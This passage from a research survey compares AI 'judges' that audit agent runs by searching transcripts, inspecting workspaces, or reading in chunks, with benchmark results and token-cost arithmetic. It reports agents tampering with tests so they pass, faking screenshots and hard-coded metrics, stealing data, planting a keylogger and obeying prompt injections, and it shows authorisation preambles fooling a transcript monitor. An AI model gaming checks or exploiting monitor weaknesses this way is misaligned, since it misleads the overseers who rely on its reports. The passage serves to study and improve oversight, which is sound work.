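The number of tool calls is a poor measure of how well a judge has searched. In another of their tests, the judge averaged 24.1 calls per run when it had only the machine's own record of events, and it found 39 of the 61 harmful runs. When it also had the agent's reasoning and code, it averaged 12.6 calls and found 42. The difference in harmful runs found is too small to favour either version.

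### When the evidence is lacking

A judge can finish its search without settling the question. The prompt in *SearchAtlas* (2026), a study of how web-search agents look for answers, doesn't allow the answer "uncertain". The judge must choose "correct" or "incorrect" and can express doubt only through a confidence score. ScopeBench also has only two verdicts, so a run in which the judge couldn't find the evidence gets the same verdict as a run in which nothing happened.

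Setia and colleagues let the judge abstain and don't count an abstention as "no harm". Confirming that a run was harmless proved much harder than detecting harm. In 75 runs by a browser agent, a judge that could inspect the browser's data but not the transcript gave a verdict on all 22 runs in which harm had occurred, and was right about 21. It abstained on 26 of the 53 harmless runs. That many abstentions is reasonable if people review the doubtful cases, but a serious drawback if nobody has time to.

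Letting the judge abstain might have helped in ScopeBench too. On the 100 runs that five people had labelled, the judge wrongly flagged nine, and in eight of those, one or two of the five people had also seen a violation. With the option to abstain, the judge could have passed these disputed runs to a person.

The notes need to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that hasn't happened. Gavel-Agent can mark an item "Not Applicable" rather than leaving it empty. If a judge of transcripts writes "searched every file edit for test files, none found", a reader can check that finding and see what the judge did not search.

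### One judge for every criterion, or one each

Dou and colleagues compared a single agent filling in all 26 checklist items with nine agents that each took a group of items and 26 agents that each took one. The 26 separate agents did best, and they say that giving one agent the whole list makes judging a long task in itself. The single agent probably stopped before it had looked for everything, which may be one reason it did worse than the 26. With Qwen3, it made about 11 reads and searches per case, fewer than one for every two items, while the 26 agents made about 76 between them, or about three per item.

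Using a separate judge for each criterion also keeps mistakes in the notes on one criterion from affecting another. But separate judges repeat work, because each has to search the transcript itself, and they can miss connections between criteria. Suppose the developer's two criteria are that the agent fixed the bug and that it left the tests alone. The judge for the first criterion will find a passing test run and may accept it. The judge for the second will find that the agent changed what the test expected, so the passing run proves very little about the fix.

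Zhuge and colleagues' benchmark partly addresses this problem by recording which requirements depend on others. For example, the requirement to plot a model's forecasts depends on the one to train the model. Each criterion could have its own judge, with the verdicts combined according to these dependencies. This would keep the searches short without treating connected criteria as separate. For the bug-fixing agent, the verdict on the fix should depend on the verdict on the tests.

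### The forbidden edit in 12 calls

Suppose the judge of the bug-fixing agent has one criterion, that the agent did not change the tests. Its starting prompt is 6,000 tokens long and contains the developer's instruction, the criterion, the tool descriptions and the agent's final report. Each retrieval returns 4,000 tokens. The search might go like this (the file name and figures are invented):

| Call | Request | What comes back |
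|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the steps that changed a file | 38 steps, most labelled only "edit file" |
| 2 | Search all tool calls for "tests/" | A page of test runs, all before step 100 |
| 3 | Search only file edits for "tests/" | Steps 140 and 212 |
| 4 | Read around step 212 | An expected total in test_invoice.py changes from 104.50 to 104.49 |
| 5 | Search tool results before step 212 for that test | At step 209 it fails, expecting 104.50 and getting 104.49 |
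| 6 | Search tool results after step 212 for that test | It passes at step 214 |
| 7 | Read step 140 | The agent creates a new test file of its own |
| 8 | Search for commands that can rewrite files without the edit tool | Three scripts, all acting on ordinary source files |
| 9 | Search the developer's messages for "test" | Only the original instruction |
| 10 | Search for later changes to test_invoice.py | None |
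| 11 | Read the agent's last listing of its changes, at step 396 | test_invoice.py is still among them |
| 12 | Give the verdict | |

The second query also matches every test run, so the first page of results ends well before step 212. Limiting the search to file edits cuts the matches to two.

The judge has the decisive evidence by call 4 and uses most of the remaining calls to look for reasons to acquit, such as the developer's permission or a later reversal of the edit. Whether a reversal matters depends on the criterion. ScopeBench counts a violation as soon as the agent issues the forbidden call, even if the call fails, so calls 10 and 11 would be unnecessary under that rule. Call 8 covers changes made through a script, which call 3 would miss.

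If the judge keeps everything, the prompt for call 12 contains 50,000 tokens, a twelfth of the transcript, plus the judge's notes. Under Gavel-Agent's rule of keeping five results in full, the prompt would contain 26,000 tokens, some shortened entries and the notes. The text of step 212 would no longer be in the prompt by call 10, so the judge would have to copy the old and new values into its notes at call 5.

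The verdict could then read: "Violation. The developer said not to change the tests. At step 212 the agent changed an expected total in test_invoice.py from 104.50 to 104.49. The test failed at step 209 and passed at step 214. The developer never gave permission, and the change was still in place at step 396." The four steps it cites come to about 6,000 tokens.

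## Inspecting files, workspaces and the state left behind

In call 8 of its search for the forbidden edit, the judge looked for scripts that could have changed a test file without the edit tool. Such a search can miss a script whose name and output don't mention the files it writes. A judge that could open the workspace would have an easier job, because it could compare the test folder with the version the developer started from. The comparison would show the changed total in test_invoice.py, however the agent had changed it.

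### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript contains the agent's requests and whatever its tools returned, which is often very little. A command that copies a file normally prints nothing, and a click may return only a screenshot of the open window. Setia and colleagues give an invented example in which a user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a group. The agent sends it, and every step looks routine. But the group includes an outside address, which a judge would discover only by looking up the group's members.

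The final state also omits failed attempts, and often omits changes that the agent later reversed. If the bug-fixing agent had restored the old total at step 390, the test folder would match the original, and a judge that saw only the folder would find nothing wrong. The judge also needs a copy from before the run, because otherwise it can't tell a file the agent deleted from a file that never existed. Version control usually supplies that copy for code, but someone has to save one in advance for a browser profile or a mail account.

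Many benchmarks check the final state with fixed scripts, each of which tests for one expected fact. The scripts take little compute and return the same result every time, but they fail when an agent takes a route their author didn't foresee. For example, a script that checks for a stolen file at one path will miss a copy saved under another name. Setia and colleagues tried such scripts on 44 harmful runs by an agent with shell access, most of them variants that reached a known harm by a different route. The scripts detected eight of the 44, including seven of the eight that followed the original route, so the low total mostly reflects the choice of variants. They suggest running a model-based judge once over a set of tasks to find the routes that the scripts miss, then writing new scripts for those.

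### Agent-as-a-Judge and DevAI

The system that gave Agent-as-a-Judge its name relied mainly on reading workspaces. Zhuge and colleagues at Meta AI and KAUST in Saudi Arabia published it in October 2024. Its figures are now out of date because the agents it judged ran on GPT-4o.

DevAI is a benchmark of 55 small AI-development tasks. Each task has a list of requirements that are either satisfied or not, 365 across the benchmark, and some optional preferences. One task asks for a script that generates images with hidden text. Its three requirements are that the script exists in a named file and follows a given blog post, that the images are in 1080p and in the results folder, and that control images contain the word "FUTURE". A judge can check the second requirement by opening the folder and inspecting the images, without reading the transcript.

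Zhuge and colleagues ran three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) on every task for up to 30 minutes each and kept the workspaces and transcripts. They designed eight modules for the judge. After adding each one, they measured how often the judge's rulings on OpenHands matched those of human experts, and left out modules that reduced agreement.

| Module added | What it does | Agreement with the experts | Kept |
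|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Gives a model the requirement and the evidence, and gets a ruling | 65.0% | Yes |
| Graph | Maps the project's files, code modules and dependencies | 76.0% | Yes |
| Read | Opens files in 33 formats, including images and video | 82.2% | Yes |
| Locate | Picks up to five files that the requirement concerns | 90.4% | Yes |
| Search | Finds related snippets of code | 86.1% | No |
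| Retrieve | Pulls relevant steps out of the transcript | 90.2% | Yes |
| Planning | Chooses the judge's next actions | 88.5% | No |
| Memory | Stores earlier judgments | 88.0% | No |

The largest gains came from showing the judge the project's layout, letting it open files, and pointing it to the right ones. Without the planning module, the other five are close to a fixed procedure that maps the workspace, opens the relevant files, and pulls out the relevant steps and rules.

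Adding search lowered the score, which is surprising given how much the field now relies on search tools. The original module ranked snippets by word matching, using BM25. Replacing it with search by meaning gave 87.7%, and fuzzy text search gave 85.5%, so every version did worse than no search. Zhuge and colleagues attribute this to the small workspaces, which had only hundreds of lines of code and would usually have fit whole in a model's context window. They expected search to be more useful in larger projects. Their result therefore provides very little evidence about searching a 600,000-token transcript.

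Reading the transcript made no difference for OpenHands but raised agreement from 83.9% to 86.6% for GPT-Pilot. Dropping the beginning of the transcript left agreement at 86.6%, while dropping the end lowered it to 82.5%, worse than having no transcript. This makes sense for requirements about results, because the end of a run usually describes the finished product, but it wouldn't carry over to a rule about conduct.

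### How well it agreed with people

Three experts from the research team judged all three agents on every requirement. This took them 58 hours, and any two experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. They spent another 28.5 hours discussing the disputed cases until they reached a consensus. The next table compares each judge with that consensus. The direct judge, which Zhuge and colleagues call LLM-as-a-Judge, is a model without the extra modules.

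| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, without the transcript | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agentic judge, without the transcript | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Direct judge, with the transcript | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agentic judge, with the transcript | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average single expert | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

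The agentic judge did better than the direct judge in all six comparisons. The direct judge's best result was 84.2% on MetaGPT, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts about 78% of the time, because MetaGPT met only 22% of its requirements. OpenHands met 43%, so rejecting everything would have scored 57%. The direct judge without the transcript scored 60.4% there and accepted only 11% of the requirements.

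With the transcript, the agentic judge also agreed with the consensus more often than the average expert did, though less often than the experts' majority vote. This comparison slightly favors the experts, because they had helped to form the consensus. The consensus is also an imperfect standard, since one expert wrote in their notes that there was no need to run the code and another reported judging it by eye. High agreement therefore shows that the judge reads a project much as a careful reviewer would, but it is weaker evidence that the programs work. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) makes the related criticism that DevAI checks program execution and output format but does not fully assess the engineering.

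The 86.5 hours of expert work would have cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour, a low wage for people who can review machine-learning code. In 2024, the agentic judge finished in 118 minutes and cost $30.58 in model calls. The direct judge took only 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because it had no modules for choosing what to read. Selective reading took roughly eleven times as long but gave much better verdicts.

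### Judging in a live copy of the environment

DevAI covers one kind of work, and its judge reads files without using the programs that made them. *AJ-Bench* covers three kinds of work, with 155 tasks and 516 labelled transcripts from web research, file and database management, and office software. For files, databases and office software, a program recreates the state the agent left by repeating the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment. The judge can then query the database, open the spreadsheet or click through the slides in this copy. In the web-research tasks, the judge opens the pages that the answer cites.

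Clicking in a document can change it, which the read-only rules for transcript judges would forbid. Here the judge has its own copy, so the original evidence is safe, but a careless click could still change what the judge sees next.

For office tasks, the judge also has a tool that shows the action and the screen at any single step of the transcript. In one example, the task was to move an image to the right side of a slide. The transcript recorded a drag between two points on the screen, but this didn't show whether the image had moved. The judge opened the last step, clicked the image in the live copy, and found its left edge at 930 pixels, to the right of the slide's centre at about 834. It then opened the first step to see where the image had started, and the third to see the drag.

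The prompt tells the judge to base its verdict on the final state and to use earlier steps only to understand how the agent got there, since the agent may have corrected an early mistake. This makes sense for the image, but for the bug-fixing agent it would lead the judge to excuse an edit that the agent later undid.

*AJ-Bench* uses F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how well a judge identifies successful runs. In web research, the judge rules on single items in an answer instead of whole runs. Two models judged the full benchmark with and without tools. Tools raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2, an average gain of 0.13.

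GPT-5 mini, with access to the environment, got the benchmark's headline score of 0.72. That score isn't high, since a judge that passed everything would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. The best direct judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.75 by reading the transcript without tools. Access to the environment therefore brought a weaker model to about the level of a much stronger one.

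The gain varied a lot by task type. For GPT-5 mini it was 0.31 on PowerPoint and 0.02 on databases, probably because a database transcript already contains the queries and their results, while an office transcript consists largely of clicks at screen coordinates. If so, much of the gain on office tasks came from information the direct judge never had, and only some from better investigation. The PowerPoint set is small, at 42 transcripts.

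Most of DeepSeek's improvement on file tasks came from wrongly failing fewer successful runs, 9% with tools compared with 30% without. It still wrongly passed 49% of the failed runs, about the same as without tools, so adding tools would give almost no benefit to someone using such a judge to catch failures on these tasks.

Tools can also make a judge worse. In tests of four more models on a subset of the tasks, tools helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on file tasks. When the researchers rebuilt the judge in a different harness, GPT-5 mini scored 0.51 on one of the two web-research sets, compared with 0.61 without tools.

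Raising the turn limit improved DeepSeek's score in every set tested, with the biggest gains when the limit was low. Increasing reasoning effort helped less reliably. GPT-5 mini did better at medium effort than at low, but worse again at high.

When the judge failed, it had usually looked in the right place, as AggAgent had. DeepSeek misread what a tool returned in about 56% of its errors on file tasks and reasoned badly from correct evidence in another 37%. It skipped a necessary tool call in only about 5%.

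One task told an agent to move every file with duplicate content into a new folder, but the agent moved only one file from each pair. The judge compared the files' contents and found that the agent had done this. It considered the strict reading of the instruction, which was the correct one, but passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible and consistent".

### Files that look right

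An agent can also produce a convincing workspace dishonestly. The judge in *WeaveBench*, a benchmark of 114 long desktop tasks, opens the files, screenshots and logs and runs its own shell checks. It splits each required output into small claims and marks each one satisfied, partly satisfied or false, citing evidence such as a line in a file or a measured value.

The judge also scores eight aspects of the work, such as the use of tools and the authenticity of the evidence, and looks for nine kinds of shortcut, including faked screenshots and hard-coded metrics. If it finds strong evidence of a shortcut, the run scores 0. Otherwise the score is min(p, d), where p is the average of the eight aspects and d is the score for the outputs, so a high p can't make up for a low d. A run passes at 0.8.

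The researchers rescored every run with a judge that saw only the final outputs, to measure how much the transcript matters. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 53.5% with this judge and 33.3% with the full judge, which also saw the transcript. Across four GPT models, pass rates were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with the full judge. Where the two judges disagreed, the researchers didn't check the verdicts against human labels, so we can't tell from the gap how many of the lost passes were undeserved. But the transcript can reveal fakes such as a screenshot that looks like an ordinary image file in the workspace, because it contains the command that drew the image.

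### Two sources of evidence for harm

The judges so far mostly ask whether an agent finished its task. Setia and colleagues ask whether it did harm, and compare what a judge finds in the transcript with what it finds in the environment. They used the same model, the same definition of harm and the same reasoning setting for three judges:

- The transcript judge is a direct judge that gets the instruction, every tool call and the agent's final message.
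- The state judge has read-only tools for inspecting the environment and sees neither the transcript nor the final message.
- The combined judge has the same kind of tools and can also read the transcript.

A variant of the combined judge, with the benchmark's own checking functions in place of the general tools, did about as well.

The tests used three sets of runs. The shell set has 45 runs on a Linux system, 44 of them harmful, with harms such as copying private data. The browser set has 75 runs, 22 of them harmful, with harms such as stealing a saved payment card or damaging a user's profile. For both sets, a separate check that the judges couldn't see established whether harm had occurred. The desktop set comes from OS-Harm, a benchmark of 150 recorded runs with human safety labels. Nobody could query those computers afterwards, so the state consists of a recording of each screen and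 the files that existed before the run.

The transcript judge and the state judge both gave verdicts on 127 harmful runs:

| Set | Harmful runs | Caught by both | State judge only | Transcript judge only | Caught by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The state judge caught 99 of the 127 harms (78%), and the transcript judge caught 76 (60%). Together they caught 109 (86%), if a run counts as harmful whenever either judge flags it.

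The state judge's lead depends on the mix of runs. It led 21 to 5 in the browser set, where a transcript shows clicks but not their effects, and trailed 39 to 41 in the desktop set. People had labelled the desktop runs from their transcripts, which probably helped the transcript judge. Many of the shell runs were variants that disguised stolen data or sent it to an unusual place, which probably hurt the transcript judge. So 78% and 60% don't reliably show how the two would compare on other work.

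The two judges made different mistakes, and this is likely to be true more generally. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The transcript showed an ordinary write, but the state judge detected the wrong card. The runs that only the transcript judge caught were mostly desktop runs in which the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the computer unchanged. In three of these runs, the instruction was a prompt injection, which is text meant to hijack the agent, planted in material it reads.

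In the shell set, the combined judge caught two harms that both of the other judges missed, because detecting them required both kinds of evidence. One was a keylogger that had not yet had any visible effect when the state judge looked. In the other case, the agent had deleted documents, and the state judge couldn't tell that they had ever been there.

### False alarms and cost

Only the desktop set has enough harmless runs with verdicts to measure false alarms well. Of its 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge wrongly flagged 6 and the state judge 14. Flagging a run whenever either judge did gave 15 false alarms, nine more than the transcript judge alone, and caught six more harms. Using both judges is worthwhile if a missed harm is serious and a person can check the alarms, but not if each alarm stops someone's work.

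A developer can also use the judges' disagreements to choose which runs a person reviews. The two judges gave different verdicts on 24 of 147 desktop runs. If a person reviewed those 24, the judges would be wrong on 15% of the remaining 123. Without any review, and counting a flag from either judge, the error rate would be 20%.

Setia and colleagues measured the cost of the two agentic judges on the desktop runs. With GPT-4.1, the state judge cost about $0.51 per transcript and the combined judge $0.27. With DeepSeek, which produced the accuracy figures reported here, the state judge cost $0.036 and took 148 seconds on average, while the combined judge cost $0.021 and took 94 seconds. The choice of model changed the cost by a factor of 13 or 14, far more than the choice of what the judge could see.

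### One judge with both kinds of evidence

A judge given both the transcript and the environment investigated much less than the state judge. On the desktop runs it made about half as many tool calls, with 7.4 calls to gather evidence compared with the state judge's 18.5. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops looking once it has an account of what happened, which would be a form of confirmation bias. In one browser run involving a payment card, the combined judge reported no harm, although the state judge had found it.

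Part of the drop may have occurred because the combined judge could get the agent's reasoning, its code and the screen from one call, while the state judge had only the screen and may have needed more calls to work out what had happened.

Setia and colleagues say in their summary that the combined judge also missed more harms than the state judge, but their figures support this only for the browser set, where the combined judge caught 20 harms and the state judge caught 21. On the desktop set, the combined judge caught three more than the state judge. On the shell set, it caught 40 of the 43 harms on which it gave a verdict, and the state judge caught 39 of 44. These differences are too small to rank the two judges.

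The better argument for keeping the transcript judge and the state judge separate is that together they caught 47 of the 61 harms in the desktop set, five more than the combined judge. The pair raised 15 false alarms, and the combined judge raised 14. On the other two sets the pair was ahead by only one or two runs, and Setia and colleagues don't rely on those margins. The pair costs more, because the state judge alone costs about 1.7 times as much as the combined judge and the transcript judge adds another call.

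These are early results. Each judge ruled only once on each run, so nobody knows how often a second ruling would differ. Each set also has runs from only one agent model. Setia and colleagues describe their tools and prompt as a first version.

### When the agent's own account changes

Setia and colleagues also tested whether the agent's account of its own work affects the verdict when its actions stay the same. They used two shell tasks that each told the agent to copy a user's files into another folder. Each task had five versions, and the agent ran each version three times, for six runs per version and 30 in total. The harmful command and its result were identical in all 30 runs.

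The versions differed in the instructions around the command. The first had none. The next three shared a short introduction and asked the agent for, respectively, a one-line confirmation, a summary and a statement that the operation had gone as specified. The last also asked for that statement, but opened with a long preamble saying that the agent worked in an isolated lab for the lead security engineer and should treat every instruction as authorised.

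| Version of the instructions | Caught by the transcript judge | Caught by the state judge | Caught by the combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| One-line confirmation | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Summary | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Compliance statement | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Compliance statement and authorisation preamble | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

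The agent's own account made little visible difference. Asking for a compliance statement instead of a one-line confirmation raised the transcript judge's catches from three to four, though six runs per version are too few to show that the account has no effect. The preamble, which the person writing the task supplies, seemed to matter more, since it cut the catches from four to one. But that drop could easily be chance, with a p-value of 0.24 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the preamble had no effect). On one task, the catches fell from three out of three to none, and the p-value was still 0.10.

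The judge's stated reasons are consistent with framing having affected its verdicts. Across the shell and browser sets, the transcript judge mentioned authority, instructions or routine work in 27 of its 31 misses. It said the agent had acted as instructed in about half of the misses, but in only one of 35 correct findings of harm. Mentions of an authorised setting, however, were about equally common in both. These are keyword counts, and nobody has checked by hand whether the judge relied on the phrases it used.

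The instructions couldn't have swayed the state judge, because it never saw their effect on the agent's account. The combined judge could read the transcript and still caught every run, which suggests that access to the files protected it. An attacker who writes the task can add a preamble without changing what the agent does, so this protection would be useful if it holds up in larger tests.

The agent's accounts in this experiment were all truthful, if selective. Setia and colleagues also tried to test whether a judge would believe a report of a deletion that never happened, but the agent refused to write it. At the higher levels, the agent also tended to add its own checks, such as listing the copied files, which gave the transcript judge honest evidence beyond the bare command.

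## Accuracy and cost against full reading and fixed chunks

The agentic judges in Setia and colleagues' harm study cost between 2 and 51 cents per transcript, depending mostly on the model. Whether searching is cheaper than reading the whole transcript also depends on the number of calls. Language models keep no state between calls, so the harness must resend the starting prompt and all earlier results with each one, and the provider charges for them again.

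### Counting the tokens

Let P be the length of the starting prompt in tokens, r the number of tokens that each retrieval adds, and T the number of calls, the last of which gives the verdict. The first call contains P tokens, the second P + r, and the last P + r(T − 1). The total input is

T·P + r·T(T − 1)/2.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. In the search for the forbidden edit, P was 6,000, r was 4,000 and T was 12, so the input comes to 72,000 + 264,000 = 336,000 tokens. Only 44,000 of these tokens are transcript text that the judge is seeing for the first time.

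A direct judge that reads the whole transcript once, with the same starting prompt, reads 606,000 tokens. A chunked judge with twelve chunks of 50,000 tokens reads 672,000, because it reads the starting prompt twelve times. Smaller chunks repeat the prompt more often, so the 20 chunks of 30,000 tokens described earlier would take 720,000.

The search uses the fewest tokens of the three methods here, but a longer search would not. It would use 576,000 tokens in 16 calls and 646,000 in 17, and the 17th call would take it past the full read. A judge that used all 30 tool calls allowed in ScopeBench and then gave its verdict would take in about two million tokens, more than three times as many as the full read.

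Prompt caching lowers the price of input that repeats the beginning of an earlier call. This makes searching much cheaper for a judge that only adds to the end of its prompt, because almost all of its input is repeated. Of the 336,000 tokens, 50,000 are new and 286,000 are repeats. If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the whole search costs as much as 78,600 new tokens, and it stays cheaper than the full read until the 46th call. Caching doesn't make a single full read cheaper, because there is no earlier call to repeat.

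The comparison changes again when the developer uses a separate judge for each of ten criteria. The direct judge then reads the same transcript ten times, but nine of those readings cost a tenth of the full price if the transcript comes first in the prompt and the criterion last. The agentic judges search for different things, so they can share only the starting prompt. The next table gives the cost of each approach in full-price input tokens, excluding any fee for storing cached text.

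| Way of reading | One criterion, no caching | One criterion, caching | Ten criteria, no caching | Ten criteria, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 12 calls per criterion | 336,000 | 78,600 | 3,360,000 | 737,400 |
| One full read per criterion | 606,000 | 606,000 | 6,060,000 | 1,151,400 |
| Twelve chunks per criterion | 672,000 | 612,600 | 6,720,000 | 1,217,400 |

With caching, the full read costs almost eight times as much as the search for one criterion, but only about 1.6 times as much for ten. With 43 or more criteria, the full read is cheaper. A direct judge could also rule on all ten criteria in one call, which would use little more than 606,000 tokens and cost less than the ten searches. The drawback is accuracy, since Dou and colleagues got better answers from a model reading whole case files when they asked about each checklist item separately.

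Trimming the judge's context can make a search more expensive. If the judge keeps only its latest five results in full, as Gavel-Agent does, a 12-call search reads 252,000 tokens instead of 336,000. But dropping old results changes the prompt after every call, so the starting prompt may be the only part that can be reused from the cache. In that case the trimmed search costs the equivalent of 192,600 tokens, against 78,600 for the search that keeps everything. Trimming saves money only in searches of about 80 calls or more.

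Short prompts also cost less to serve, although providers charge a flat price per token. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found that three open-weight models on rented graphics processors cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token context window as with a 16,000-token one. Anyone who runs a judge on their own hardware pays that difference directly. Short prompts also did little damage to agents' work. In the same paper, coding agents that replaced their entire history with a short written summary after every action lost at most 3.3 points on two benchmarks.

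### Why real searches cost more than the formula suggests

According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), searches for files took up about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their cost, averaged over several benchmarks. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per run when the files had descriptive names and sat in one folder, and 7 to 16 when the names were random and the folders were nested ten deep. Eight extra calls would increase the search for the forbidden edit from 336,000 tokens to 880,000, or from 78,600 to 161,800 with caching. Preparing a transcript well therefore reduces both the number of calls the judge makes and how much each call repeats.

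Limiting what each retrieval returns also helps. The harness for Li and colleagues' judge cuts any command output of 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens) or more and prompts the judge to try a different command. Halving r from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens would reduce the uncached search to 204,000 tokens.

Two studies that both report "tokens per transcript" may be counting different things, because an agent's total billed input can be much larger than any single call. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent that kept its full history through a task of 120 dependent links was using only about 33,000 tokens per call by the end, but the provider had billed it for 2.37 million input tokens, around 70 times as much. According to the same paper, counting each message's usage more than once can also inflate a total by up to 3.49 times.

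The formula also leaves out the judge's own output. A judge that makes 12 calls writes something in each one, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. Searching can also take longer, because the judge has to wait for each result before choosing its next request, while a chunked judge can read its chunks at the same time.

### All three ways of reading, tested on court records

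Using fewer tokens doesn't help much if the judge is wrong more often. Dou and colleagues tested all three ways of reading on one task, filling in the 26-item checklist for a civil rights lawsuit from its court documents. They scored the answers against values that people had extracted from expert-written summaries of the same cases. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

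For the full reading, GPT-4.1 received all the documents in date order and answered questions about one item at a time. For the chunked reading, a model read the record in 16,000-token chunks, also for one item at a time. With each new chunk, it received the values found so far and could keep them or add to them. The agentic version, Gavel-Agent, used 26 separate agents that each searched for one item.

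| Way of reading | Model | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | about 4.4 million |
| Agentic search | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 | 2.8 million |
| Fixed chunks | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 | about 6.8 million |

All three scores are low. GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it extracted the values from the experts' short summaries, which contain little besides the relevant facts. Finding the facts in the records is harder than extracting the values once the facts are found.

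The comparison between search and chunked reading is the cleaner one because both used the same model. Search scored 4.7 points higher with 59% fewer tokens. The chunked reader had very high recall, as expected from reading every page, but it made more mistakes. It usually kept wrong values from early chunks to the end, and it filled in items that should have been empty. Gavel-Agent had higher precision and lower recall than the other methods.

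The scoring may be a little unfair to the chunked reader. The reference values come from an expert's summary, which leaves things out. A reader that goes through every document will find some true values that are missing from the summary, and the score counts them as errors.

A chunked judge that carries its notes forward can accumulate errors. For example, it might mistake the test file created at step 140 for a forbidden change and note a violation. The violation would then stay in its notes through the remaining chunks, and nothing would prompt the judge to go back and check it. A chunked judge avoids this only by starting each chunk without its earlier notes.

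The full reading is harder to compare with the others because it used GPT-4.1, a more expensive model than Qwen3 30B-A3B. Its 3.4-point lead could come from the model, the way of reading, or both. Dou and colleagues didn't run Gavel-Agent on the strongest commercial models because of the cost.

Gavel-Agent uses fewer tokens than full reading but may not cost less. Caching helps most when the same text is read repeatedly, and the full reader answers 26 questions about the same documents. If the documents came first in the prompt and repeated input cost a tenth of the normal price, the 4.4 million tokens would cost about as much as 600,000 new ones. Gavel-Agent rebuilds its prompt after every action, so it could reuse much less of its 2.8 million. At equal prices per token, full reading could well be cheaper, although an open-weight model such as Qwen3 usually costs less per token.

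Dou and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten medical reviews from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. The reviews averaged about 60,000 tokens. A biology student drew up a 29-item checklist and extracted 427 reference values from the reviews' plain-language summaries. Gavel-Agent scored highest this time, at 39.5, and used 77% fewer tokens than full reading and 83% fewer than chunks. It again had higher precision and lower recall than the others. Ten reviews is a small sample, but this result makes it less likely that the first one depended on something specific to court records.

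Neither set of documents consists of agent transcripts. A court record states its filing date plainly and often repeats it. The checklist items most like the forbidden edit are the rare ones, such as settlement terms, which appeared in only 8 of 100 cases in another experiment by Dou and colleagues. In that experiment, chunked reading recalled 36.6 points more of the settlement information than summaries written by five leading models. The comparison isn't fair because the summaries had limited space, but the result fits the idea that reading everything is the safest way to find something that appears only once.

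### Keeping the model the same

Two studies of other tasks avoid the problem of comparing different models. Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven benchmarks of questions about long documents. Each model was tested both with the whole input in its prompt and with the input in files, parts of which it could open with ordinary command-line tools. If its conversation reached a set length, the model wrote a summary and started a new conversation, but this didn't happen on most questions.

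Selective reading did about as well as full reading or better. Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than with the full input, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.0 and 30.9 points higher. Some documents were longer than Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, so its largest gains may come partly from inputs it couldn't read in full. Belcak and colleagues estimate that costs fell by a factor of at least 4.4, and in one case by a factor of 233. Their cost model also includes the savings from serving shorter prompts, so these estimates are larger than the savings a customer would see on a bill.

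One of their findings supports the token arithmetic. On two of the benchmarks, longer documents did not make the conversation much longer. If the same holds for a judge's searches, a transcript twice as long would take twice as many tokens to read in full but hardly any more to search. But a reader can stop once it finds the answer to a benchmark question, whereas a judge has more to check before it can clear a longer run.

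Belcak and colleagues did not test a chunked reader. In *When Do Agents Help?*, Metzger (2026) effectively tested all three ways of reading with one model, on the task of matching passages of classical texts to their English translations. On ten long Buddhist discourses, a single call recovered 71% of the matches that human editors made, and an agent recovered 84%, or 92% after a second model reviewed its work. When Metzger cut the same texts into chunks, the single call, the agent, and the reviewed agent each recovered 93%.

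The chunks were better than any that a real judge would have, because Metzger used the editors' matches to decide where to cut. The task also suits chunks, since each passage and its translation sit at about the same place in their texts, whereas the evidence for a verdict on an agent may be split between an instruction at the start and an edit in the middle. Still, the result shows that a single call can fail on a long text and do well on the same text in pieces. Searching helped when the text was long, but on 452 shorter passages the agent's lead over the single call was only half a point, which could be chance.

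### AgentHorizon: the same models with and without tools

*AgentHorizon* is the largest direct comparison of reading and searching on records of computer use. Lù and colleagues had professional annotators write pairs of closely related instructions and record themselves carrying out each one on a Windows, Mac or Linux computer. Each recording counts as a success for its own instruction and a failure for the other. In one example, the instruction asked for a triangle in a logo, but the logo in the recording had a pentagon. The person then recoloured and exported the logo as requested, so the job looked finished.

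The dataset has 1,373 items, of which 850 are failures and 523 are successes. Lù and colleagues started with 850 possible successes but dropped 327 because reviewers had doubts about them that nobody could resolve. The items have a median of 121 steps, and the longest has 358.

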